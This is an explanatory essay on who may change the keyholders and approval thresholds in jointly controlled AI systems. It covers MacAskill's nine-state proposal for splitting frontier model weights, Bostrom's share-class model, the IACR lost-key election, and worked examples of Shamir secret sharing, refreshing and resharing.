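# Who may change the keyholders and thresholds of jointly controlled AI systems

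## Keyholders, thresholds and the rules for changing them

Under joint control of an AI system, several parties, called keyholders, each hold a key, and a set number of them must approve before anyone can take certain steps. These steps might include unlocking the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy and run), operating the chips it runs on, or changing the rules it works under. Keyholders may be people, organisations or states.

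Keyholders die, resign, lose their keys and fall out with one another. Every joint-control arrangement therefore needs rules on who may add or remove a keyholder, replace a key or lower the number of approvals required. These rules matter as much as the keys, because a party that can choose the keyholders can pick people who are likely to approve what it wants.

### Why share control

The case for joint control begins with how few people now decide how AI systems behave. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill observed that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems with a good deal of discretion, and that a handful of companies, or a few people inside them, decide how the systems use that discretion. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, applies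 a similar worry to states. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought wants no single country to control the still more capable systems that might follow, chiefly to reduce the risk of a world dictatorship. It also wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

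That second wish has a longer history. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill describing a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and can debate what it values before anything makes the answer permanent. If the hard questions of value are to stay open that long, nobody should be able to settle in the meantime what the most powerful systems are for, and joint control is a way to prevent that.

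An international project has drawbacks, and Forethought calls its own support for one tentative. More parties mean more bureaucracy and more places from which secrets can leak, and a slow project may fall behind its rivals. A monopoly could also make control of frontier AI easier to seize. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI today as having no single centre of control, because laboratories, investors and others each have some power that they can use alone. A joint project with a monopoly would replace some of those separate powers with a single power shared by several parties. If a small group could then change who those parties are, it would be easier for someone to take control than it is now.

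### Approval by k of n

Most joint control uses k-of-n approval, in which any k of the n keyholders are enough and k is called the threshold. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which introduced one of cryptography's standard methods for this, starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, because every such group must face a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist must carry 252 keys.

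The threshold, k, determines how many of the n keyholders are needed to act and how many can block action. With seven keyholders and a threshold of five, any five can act and any three can block, since the other four are too few to approve. Shamir saw that this was a choice about power as well as security. If everyone must consent, each member has a veto that can paralyse the group, so the designer sets k and n to let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority stop it.

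Joint control comes in three forms, which differ in what enforces it. In the first, a dealer splits a secret into shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and the signing device accepts any three cards, assembles a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. The device needs no list of executives, because anyone with a valid share counts toward the three.

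In another form, each keyholder has a complete key, and a device or program counts signatures against a list of accepted signers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose a controller that stands between an AI system and the machinery it steers, such as a car's brakes. The controller loads only signed rules, and the designers can require signatures from any M of N authorised people. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a comparable check on AI chips, where the power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, applies the method to AI agents that have halted and may not restart themselves. Registered people must sign before an agent resumes, and in the k-of-n version a person who signs twice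 counts once. Fernandez simulated 2,000 attempts to capture a decision with one key when two were required, and none succeeded. This is evidence that the program counts correctly, but an attacker who could edit the list of signers would not need to get around the count.

The third form is a vote in an institution. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a single AGI project run by the US government, in which Congress gives a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Votes can also carry conditions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats approval as a set of minimum requirements, such as sufficiently low bias in a system that filters job applications, and argues for a separate authorisation for each use. Such a vote depends on law and the willingness of staff to obey it.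 Someone with physical access to the weights could ignore the result, but could not ignore a missing share.

### Operating rules and amendment rules

The operating rule sets how many keyholders must approve a use of the system, such as a release of weights or a large training run. The amendment rule governs four changes: adding a keyholder, removing one, rotating a key (replacing it so that the old one no longer works) and changing the threshold.

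Changing the threshold shifts power openly, but adding or removing keyholders, or rotating their keys, can shift it less visibly. In a group of seven keyholders with a threshold of five, three objectors can block an action. If the group adds two members and keeps the threshold at five, the share needed to act falls from more than two thirds to a bare majority, and blocking takes five objectors. If the group instead removes two members, each of the remaining five has a veto. Key rotation is mostly routine, but somebody has to vouch that the new key belongs to the existing keyholder, and vouching falsely gives that keyholder's seat to someone else.

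How a keyholder is removed depends heavily on the form of joint control. An institution can dismiss a member by resolution. A list of signers can be edited. In Fernandez's scheme, the register records when a signer was revoked, and the program rejects approvals signed after that moment while earlier ones stay valid. A split secret has no such list, and Shamir notes that an executive's share is gone only when the executive makes it completely inaccessible, "even to himself". A dismissed keyholder who keeps a copy can therefore still help reconstruct the secret. Later cryptographers found ways to make old shares useless, though these require some coordination.

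### The effective threshold

Some designs apply the same rule to using the keys and to changing the keyholders or thresholds. Fernandez's register is read-only to the running system, and any change to it needs the same kind of signed approval as restarting a halted agent. Other designs set different thresholds for the two, and in those designs the stated threshold can be misleading.

Suppose that seven keyholders guard a model's weights in a vault that checks signatures against a list. Releasing the weights takes five approvals. Changing the list takes only three, perhaps because the designers thought of it as administration and wanted to be able to replace a sick member quickly. Three keyholders want to release the weights and the other four do not. The three don't have enough approvals for a release, but they can replace two of their opponents' keys on the list with new keys that they control.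 They then use their five keys to approve the release, and the vault opens without any of its rules being broken.

The effective threshold is the size of the smallest group that can cause an action by any route, including by changing the rules first. In this vault, it is three for a release, even if the operating rule requires more. If an even smaller group could change the amendment rule, the effective threshold would fall to that group's size. Because three is less than half of seven, two separate groups of three could each vote to expel the other, and the outcome would depend on which group reached the vault first.

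A split secret resists this manoeuvre, but not all similar ones. Three holders of shares can declare four colleagues dismissed, but they are still two shares short of the threshold unless somebody has kept the whole secret and will issue new shares. Unequal shares create a different weakness. Shamir describes a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with a threshold of three, so the president can sign alone. A group that later gave one member extra shares would lower the effective threshold without changing the official one.

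The equipment can also provide a way around the threshold. In the design by Wang and colleagues, the M-of-N requirement applies to the rules, but a separate key signs the software module that enforces them. That module contains the public key it uses to check the rules. Whoever can sign a new module could presumably release one that accepts rules signed by different people, so the effective threshold also depends on how many people control the module's signing key. Similarly, if Congress creates a board by statute, it can change the board by statute, so the board's voting threshold only partly determines who has control.

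### When nobody can act

The obvious remedy for the vault is to require five of seven keyholders for changes as well as releases. This closes the short cut, but if three keyholders die, lose their keys or refuse to take part, the remaining four can neither release the weights nor appoint replacements. Fernandez's proof that every lasting halt ends in a signed human decision similarly does not cover compromised signers or signing devices that nobody can reach.

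The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of the people who design such systems, had this problem in its own 2025 election. The page for the IACR (2025) election names a committee of three, and each member held part of the key for decrypting the result. The association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, explains that all three parts were necessary so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, so nobody could count the votes that had been cast. *WTF*, a news report by heise online, remarked that the cryptographers had thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

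Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) recorded that the association announced a new election in which two of three keys would be enough. According to NDTV, Yung resigned and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association could make these changes because the power to appoint trustees and call elections did not depend on the lost key. The changes protected the next election but did not recover the votes already cast. They also gave up the original guarantee, since two trustees can now collude. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested requiring three of five keys instead, which would keep any two trustees from colluding and survive the loss of two keys.

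A table can show the trade-off exactly for the vault's seven keyholders, assuming that changes to the list take effect immediately and that no outsider can intervene.

| Approvals to release weights | Approvals to change the list | Smallest group that can force a release | Lost keys that leave no release and no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

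In every row the last two figures add up to eight, one more than the number of keyholders. Under these assumptions, each step that makes capture harder makes deadlock easier by the same amount. Requiring six approvals for changes, as in the third row, gives no further protection against a release, and losing two keys is enough to freeze the list. More keyholders would make both capture and deadlock harder, but there would be more keys to guard and more people to replace.

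Counting keys also cannot separate an accident from an objection. To a vault, a keyholder who has died and a keyholder who refuses on principle look alike: neither signs. A rule that lets the others replace anyone who fails to respond will rescue the group from the first and may let it get rid of the second, who could be doing exactly what the arrangement was for. Designers who want protection from both capture and deadlock have to look beyond the thresholds, to appointments, consent and timing. Five questions therefore apply to any system of joint control:

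- Who appoints the keyholders? If one minister chooses all seven and can dismiss them at will, the effective threshold is one. An appointing body outside the group can, on the other hand, fill seats that the group itself is too depleted to fill.
- How many must agree to a change? The figure to compare is the lowest one on any route to the action, including the rule for changing the amendment rule.
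- Must the removed party consent? A right to refuse protects a dissenter from expulsion. It also protects a keyholder whose key has been stolen or who has stopped answering.
- Is there a time delay between the approval of a change and its taking effect? A month's wait would let the four outmanoeuvred keyholders notice and respond, provided that the rules gave them something to respond with. It would equally leave a thief's key in force for a month.
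- What happens in deadlock? The system may stop for good, fall back on some default, or pass to an outside authority, and in the last case that authority belongs in the count of who controls it.

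## A proposal to split AI weights among founding states

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill described in unusual detail how several states could jointly hold a frontier AI system, and included a draft treaty in plain English. He warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but they are concrete enough to show who could change the keyholders.

The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it approved, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Half of its computing power would be on US soil and the rest in other founding states.

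### Counting founders and counting equity

If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a share, for example by Shamir's method. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill intends this to stop the US from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

Under this proposal, each founder counts equally, so New Zealand has as much say as the US. Any six founders can unlock the weights, and any four can block them from being unlocked. The Five Eyes countries would therefore need one more founder to unlock the weights, and the four chip-supply countries could block them by acting together. Six founders could also unlock the weights without the US.

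Countries would instead vote on the project's decisions according to their equity. The US would have 52%, and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries "in good standing", which broadly means those that refrain from training frontier models without permission. Non-founders could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could also buy equity, but not vote. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well under 1% and no seat, although it would still hold a full share of the secret.

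Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Everyone except the US holds a combined 48% of the votes, so the US can block any major decision, but it needs at least five other founders to agree before it can pass one. The plan, described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), deliberately gives other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and lets the US "call the shots day to day", which should make the project easier to agree on and less bureaucratic.

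Releasing the weights is a major decision, so a vote to release them fails if the US objects. But six other founders, with less than 15% of the votes between them, hold enough shares to decrypt the weights anyway. This would break the project's rules, but the cryptography would not stop them if they had access to the encrypted copy.

The leaders of all nine founders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, again as a guard against the US. MacAskill does not specify how many leaders must act together. If one is enough, any founder could shut the project down. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he admits that the US plausibly wouldn't accept this. In a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own.

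### If changing the founders is an ordinary decision

In the main text, MacAskill's examples of major decisions are alignment targets (the basic values and rules that the AI is trained to follow), releases of weights, and deployment. He does not mention adding or removing a founder, though the list is open-ended and he may well have meant it to cover such changes. If it does not, the US would decide them, because it makes every decision that is not major.

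If the US and four other founders wanted to unlock the weights and the other four refused, five of nine would be too few. But if changing the founders were an ordinary decision, the US could use its 52% of the votes to expel two of the opponents, and five of seven would be enough. It could instead admit three friendly states as founders, which would make eight of twelve. Even with no allies, it could admit fifteen compliant newcomers and have sixteen of twenty-four, or expel everyone else. On paper, the effective threshold for unlocking would be one founder. A formal decision to release the weights would still need two-thirds of the votes.

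As with any split secret, a vote on membership would not by itself cancel old shares or create new ones. This protects outvoted founders only while the model they hold shares in still matters. The project would keep training new models, and someone would have to encrypt and split each one. If only the states then listed as founders received the new shares, an expelled state would hold a share in an outdated model but not in its successor.

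The kill switches, which exist to restrain the US, are less protected. The main text does not make removing them a major decision, and if it is an ordinary one, the US could vote to remove them.

### What the draft treaty provides

The appendix partly closes this gap, because its longer list of major decisions includes amendments to the treaty. The treaty names the nine founders, so adding or removing one would presumably take an amendment, which the US could not pass with 52%.

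The appendix also defines a major decision as one that needs two-thirds of the votes, but omits the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill presents the treaty as a fuller version of the same proposal. As written, though, it makes the amendment rule weaker than the rule for unlocking the weights. The US would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, and it could get them from the non-founders, who may hold up to 33% of the votes. An amendment could therefore pass by 85 to 15 with all eight other founders opposed, and it could remove their status as founders.

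The draft covers admission more fully than departure:

- **Admission.** The treaty invites all other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, to join. Turning away an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision. The default is therefore to admit, and the US can defeat any motion to exclude. There is no procedure for a new member to become a founder and receive a share of the secret.
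- **Expulsion.** There is no procedure for this either. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, which might stretch to expelling a member that breaks them. It could not be used against the US, because the others cannot reach two-thirds without American votes.
- **Withdrawal.** The draft has no clause on leaving. If four founders left with their shares, the remaining five could agree unanimously and still be one share short of the six that the encryption requires.
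- **Amendment.** Two-thirds of the votes are enough, with no separate consent from the state that an amendment affects and no time delay.

The treaty contains no mention of the split weights or the kill switches, and no rule on who decides whether a disputed question is major. If an ordinary majority decides that, the decision is up to the US.

### When company equity leaves the count

Only countries vote, but MacAskill leaves open what happens to the total number of votes when companies buy equity. If companies bought the whole 23% and it was no longer counted, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The US could then amend anything alone under the draft treaty, while the only remaining limit under the main text would be the requirement that the founders agree.

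This depends on how the project counts votes. If company equity still counts toward the total but nobody votes it, the US stays at 52%. It is also unclear how the reserved 10% would count, because part of it would go to non-member countries, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| Who buys the 23%, and how it counts | Votes held by the US | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds | Can the other eight founders block an amendment that all other voters support? |
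|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy it and vote | 52 of 100 (52%) | 14.7 | No |
| Companies buy it, and the total stays at 100 | 52 of 100 (52%) | 14.7 | Yes |
| Companies buy it, and the total falls to 77 | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | None | No |
| Companies buy it, and the reserved 10% has no votes either | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | None | No |

The last column applies the draft treaty, which counts votes alone. Under the main text any four founders could block in every row.

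The margin in the 67.5% case is thin. The US has at least two-thirds of the vote only while no more than 78 votes are counted, so other countries would need to buy just over one percentage point of the 23 to bring it back below two-thirds. If the reserved 10% had no votes, they would need to buy more than eleven.

The US might hold more than two-thirds of the votes before any company buys equity. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and if unsold equity carries no votes, the US starts with 67.5% and keeps that share until other countries buy in. Neither list of major decisions includes the timing of the sales, so the US might be able to decide by itself how long it stays above two-thirds.

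### A treaty with an end date

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements are due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed. The draft does not say who would appoint this committee, and whoever does would have some control over when the five-year period begins.

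Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) reasons that if AI progress became very fast, the first project to build AGI might turn into a de facto world government, and that people will design a better one after more thought and with help from AGI. It also argues for fixing each country's voting power in advance, because a country could otherwise gain votes by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. But fixed weights could become badly out of proportion over the years, which is another reason to set a date for revising them.

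The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which the US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes under an interim agreement, and a cap on newcomers' votes ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the US had to win at least some European votes. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. MacAskill's draft has no comparable rule for resolving a deadlock.

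The US promised to renegotiate in return for its early dominance, and it kept that promise. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the US at 40% of the votes. They also ended the American company's management of the satellites.

Everyone negotiating in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could count on a stronger position later. The US gave up long-term influence for speed and short-term control. With AGI, the American lead might grow instead, and Forethought concedes that the US may then be less willing to make such a trade. For the smaller founders, this is the main weakness of the interim clause, which reopens their position as keyholders up to five years after AGI, when the US may need them least. A founder that expects to lose its veto might also be tempted to use it while it can.

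A promise to renegotiate can also go unfulfilled. The UN Charter provides for a conference to review it, as a concession to the many countries that opposed the veto of the five permanent members of the Security Council. *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years*, published by the German political foundation Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, notes that the conference was supposed to take place within ten years, but it has never been held. Calling it requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and nine members of the Security Council, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement obliged the US government to convene the talks.

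MacAskill's clause has a deadline but does not specify who must call the negotiations or what happens if they fail. If the interim rules simply continue, the US has a strong incentive to stall. If they lapse, the founders lose their legal claim to a say, and control goes to whoever physically holds the data centres and the weights.

### Objections and replies

Forethought also posted the note on the discussion site LessWrong, where one reader called the plan a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. The reader argued that the US can make ordinary decisions alone and that the Five Eyes have the 67% needed for major ones. The reader is right about ordinary decisions but misread the 67%, which is the combined share of all nine founders. If the smaller founders split their 15% evenly, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%, and under the main text they would also need a sixth founder. However,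 if company equity were not counted, the draft treaty would let the US make major decisions alone, which is worse than what the reader feared.

The same reader doubted that other countries would sign, because China would want more say and Europe has grown wary of the US. MacAskill grants in the note that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He defends it by arguing that the US would probably refuse to have less influence, and that countries outside an American project would have hardly any control over AGI.

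In response to MacAskill's own worry about concentrated power, another reader thought that sharing the project among several nations would reduce the danger considerably. The reader's reasons were that one private company might pull ahead of the rest, and that the heads of the leading AI companies may be more of a clique than the heads of several governments. This argument is weaker the more easily the smaller founding states can lose their seats.

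Two further objections concern the project as a whole. One reader asked about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, and thought it had failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun. Another, commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, thought that a project with many member states could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Splitting the weights only partly answers the second objection, because it keeps a single founder from decrypting a stored copy but not from learning how its staff built the model.

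MacAskill has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. In Forethought's newsletter version, he explains that he now thinks AI-driven software progress is more likely to be relatively muted, and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to solve alignment.

### Buying control instead of amending the rules

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and that people, funds and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. This would avoid a new treaty organisation, at least at first. Bostrom argues that company law and property rights are better tested than any structure invented for AGI, and much quicker to use. Wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would also have a personal interest in preventing the host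 government from seizing the company.

Control would depend on who owned which class of shares. In Bostrom's example, each class A share has one vote, each class B share has ten, and each class C share has a thousand. All three classes earn profits. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to key parties as founder shares. He stresses that the numbers are illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely.

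With these numbers, a small purchase could decide who controls the company. If it had issued one million class A shares and 2,000 class C shares, there would be three million votes. A buyer who acquired 1,501 class C shares would have a majority of the votes with about 0.15% of the shares. A supermajority requirement for amendments would not prevent this, because the purchase would not change any rule. Bostrom suggests that a limit, perhaps 20%, could apply to any single country, but he does not specify whether it would count shares or votes. If it counted shares, this buyer would be far below the limit.

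MacAskill's plan allows some of this, since 23% of the equity is for sale, but no purchase can affect the count of founders. Bostrom's plan has no such count, but the other shareholders cannot ordinarily vote an owner out, a protection MacAskill's founders lack. An owner loses influence when they sell shares, when the company issues new shares to others, or when a government forces a sale.

The last of these involves the host government, which has the most power over the list of owners. Bostrom assumes in his main example that this is the US. The government could still regulate the company or even halt its most advanced work, and he suggests that it might offer other countries the right to buy class C shares if they join its export restrictions on chips. He therefore wants it to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell. As a backstop,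 he proposes giving keys to a group of countries so that any two-thirds of them could halt the data centres by withholding their signed messages.

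## Replacing the holders of a split secret

MacAskill's draft treaty does not specify what happens when a founder leaves with its share. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have known how to give the remaining keyholders, or a new group, fresh shares of the same secret without ever assembling it. Whether this removes the old keyholders depends on what happens to their old shares.

### Splitting a number

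Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 20 counts as 3 and −6 counts as 11. In Shamir's method, a dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Keyholder 1 receives f(1) = 8, keyholder 2 receives f(2) = 11 and keyholder 3 receives f(3) = 14.

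Two points determine a line, so any two keyholders can work out its value at zero, which is the secret. Keyholders 1 and 2 double the first share and subtract the second to get 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Keyholders 2 and 3 compute 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5, and keyholders 1 and 3 compute (3 × 8 − 14) ÷ 2 = 5. The multipliers, known as Lagrange weights, depend only on which keyholders take part.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Keyholder 1 knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but for each of the 17 possible secrets there is exactly one such line, and the random slope makes them all equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this. For a threshold of three, the dealer adds an x² term with a random coefficient, and for higher thresholds, further powers of x. In practice the modulus is a much larger prime, because it must exceed both the secret and the number of keyholders.

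### Refreshing the shares

Shamir pointed out that a dealer can change every share and keep the secret by choosing a new line with the same value at x = 0. Adding 6x does this, because 6x is zero there. The line becomes 5 + 9x, and the shares become 14, 6 and 15.

Keyholders 1 and 2 can still recover the secret, since 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which counts as 5. A thief who copied keyholder 1's share before the refresh and keyholder 2's share after it gets 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, which is wrong. The thief learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits the two stolen numbers equally well. But a thief who copied both shares before the refresh can still recover the secret, since 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

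A refresh therefore stops anyone from combining old shares with new ones, but old shares still work with each other. Each keyholder has to delete both the old share and the amount added to it. If keyholder 1 keeps a note of the 6, subtracting it from 14 gives the old share.

The keyholders can do all this without a dealer. Each picks a random line that starts at zero, sends every other keyholder the value meant for them, and adds up the values received. The 6x in the example could be the sum of x, 2x and 3x from the three keyholders.

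A similar trick restores a lost share. If keyholder 3 loses their share, 15, the other two can agree on a random line that is zero at x = 3, such as 2x − 6, and add its values to their own shares. Keyholder 1 sends 14 − 4 = 10 and keyholder 2 sends 6 − 2 = 4. Keyholder 3 extends the line through these values to x = 3 and gets −2, which counts as 15. At x = 0 this line gives 16 instead of the secret, so keyholder 3 doesn't learn the secret. Keyholders 1 and 2 could use the same steps to compute a share for a fourth person without keyholder 3's agreement.

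### Moving the secret to a new group

A refresh keeps the same keyholders and threshold. Changing either requires resharing. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) treats resharing as the general problem. In its approach, each participating keyholder acts as the dealer of a piece of the secret.

Suppose the group wants four keyholders and a threshold of three. Keyholders 1 and 2 multiply their refreshed shares, 14 and 6, by their Lagrange weights, 2 and −1. The results, 28 and −6, both equal 11 modulo 17, and their sum equals 5. Keyholders 1 and 2 then each treat their 11 as a new secret and split it among the four new keyholders using a random curve.

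| | New keyholder 1 | New keyholder 2 | New keyholder 3 | New keyholder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old keyholder 1: 11 + 2x + x² | 14 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| From old keyholder 2: 11 + 4x + 3x² | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 |
| New share (the sum) | 15 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The new shares lie on the curve 5 + 6x + 4x². New keyholders 1, 2 and 3 can check this by combining their shares: 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 8 = 5. Two shares happen to equal 8 because the modulus is small, but this does no harm because they belong to different positions on the curve.

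Old keyholder 3 took no part, and the others didn't need its consent. Any two of the three could have moved the secret to any four people. This gives them no new power over the secret, because the same two could have recovered it anyway. The arithmetic of a split secret therefore requires at least as many shares to reshare it as to use it, a minimum that the vault with the editable list of signers did not have.

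After the threshold is raised, old keyholders 1 and 2 can still recover the secret from their old shares by computing 2 × 14 − 6 = 22. The effective threshold therefore stays at two until enough of the old shares are destroyed.

### What the protocols assume

Cryptographers first took up refreshing as a defence against computer viruses. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an attacker who can completely control up to a fixed fraction of the machines in a network at once, and can move to different machines in every round. The system reboots each machine the attacker leaves. Over time, such a mobile adversary may have controlled every machine.

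An ordinary split secret fails against this attacker, who can collect shares one by one over the years. Ostrovsky and Yung had the machines re-randomise the shares continually, and proved that this keeps the secret safe if detection keeps pace with infection and a reboot loads clean software from read-only memory. They also required every machine to be able to erase part of its memory, noting that protection is otherwise impossible. Schultz (2007), in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, judged the scheme infeasible in practice because each refresh uses demanding general-purpose methods for joint computation.

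*Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, replaced those methods with the simple addition of random lines and curves described above. In its example, a secret has to last five years, and refreshing the shares weekly gives an attacker one week instead of five years to collect enough of them. Moti Yung, the trustee whose lost key part later stopped the IACR's count, co-wrote both papers, and the second includes the method for restoring a lost share. That method could not have helped in the IACR election, because the two remaining trustees were one part short.

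Herzberg and colleagues assume a shared clock, a channel on which everyone receives every message, and that fewer than half of the keyholders are corrupt in any period. A keyholder is corrupt if an attacker knows their share or if they break the rules, and one who is corrupt during a refresh counts as corrupt in the periods before and after it. With nine keyholders, the guarantee covers at most four corrupt ones and a threshold of five. MacAskill's six of nine falls just outside it because the honest keyholders must be able to carry on alone, and if five of the nine were corrupt, the other four could not reach a threshold of six. Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Announcement*, later took up the harder case in which most of the keyholders are dishonest.

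Desmedt and Jajodia's resharing scheme needs only eight messages when two old keyholders deal to four new ones. According to Schultz, it works against attackers who only listen, but an old keyholder who sends false numbers can leave the new group with useless shares. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) added checks on what the old keyholders send. Schultz describes a 2002 version by Wong, Wang and Wing as a complete network protocol that withstands cheating by old keyholders, provided that every new keyholder is honest while it runs. The new group can detect cheating but not identify the cheater, so it may have to retry with one set of old keyholders after another.

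The number of possible sets of keyholders grows exponentially with the size of the network. With seven keyholders and a threshold of five, there are only 21, so this growth hardly matters for a board or a group of states. Having to trust every newcomer is a more serious problem for them, because a faction that wants control has good reason to put its own people in the new group.

Schultz wanted a protocol that would also work over an unreliable network. An earlier scheme did this, but its shares grew exponentially in size. One implementation of it exchanged 47 kilobytes to tolerate one faulty server, 3.4 megabytes for two and 220 megabytes for three. Traffic in Schultz's protocol grows with the fourth power of the number of servers, so larger groups exchange far less data than under the earlier scheme. The protocol tolerates corrupt members in both the old and new groups, as long as they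 make up less than a third of each.

If two of seven old keyholders may be corrupt, for example, the others cannot wait for more than five replies, since two keyholders may never answer. Two of those five replies may come from the corrupt keyholders, so only three are certain to be honest, and the threshold can be at most three. The vault's five-of-seven rule would not be possible. Anyone who wants a high threshold has to accept that a few silent keyholders can prevent resharing.

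Later work made membership changes routine. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses dynamic proactive secret sharing, which lets people join or leave the keyholder set in every period without changing the secret. CHURP (2019) is a protocol of this kind. Such protocols usually require that no more than a fixed number of keyholders be corrupt in any one period. That is hard to guarantee when anyone may join, because one attacker could apply under many names.

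The preprint *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) combines most of these ideas for services such as private database lookup, where servers apply a shared key to a request without seeing its content. The servers generate the key jointly, so no dealer ever knows it, and they use it without assembling it. They can refresh their shares or pass them to new servers with a different threshold, and the data protected by the key stays valid. Sharma and Srivastava credit Baecker and colleagues with a 2025 proactive design for such a service, but add more checks and mathematics meant to resist quantum computers. Each request must pass through a quorum of servers in turn, with a proof at every step. As in 1991, the system is secure only if an attacker obtains too few shares in any one period to recover the key, and honest servers erase their old shares.

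### How resharing can go wrong

One dishonest keyholder can ruin a refresh. If someone submits an update of 1 + 6x instead of 6x, the shares become 15, 7 and 16. These are consistent with each other, but they now give 2 × 15 − 7 = 23, which counts as 6. Once the keyholders have deleted their old shares, the secret is lost, and they may not find out until they try to use it.

Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing. The dealer of each update publishes its coefficients in a disguised form that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. Each recipient can check their value against the disguised coefficients and confirm that the update starts at zero. If the check fails, the recipient accuses the dealer, who can answer by revealing the disputed value and proving that it matches the encrypted message sent earlier. This shows which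 of the two is at fault, and the others ignore updates from a dealer who cheated.

Wong and Wing showed that in resharing, valid pieces are necessary but not sufficient for valid new shares. In the example, old keyholder 1 could deal 12 + 2x + x², starting from 12 instead of 11. All four pieces would lie on a proper curve, but the new group would end up with shares of the wrong secret, 6. The new keyholders therefore also need proof that each dealer started from the right number. Sharma and Srivastava's protocol requires such a proof, which links what each old server deals to a public certificate of its old share.

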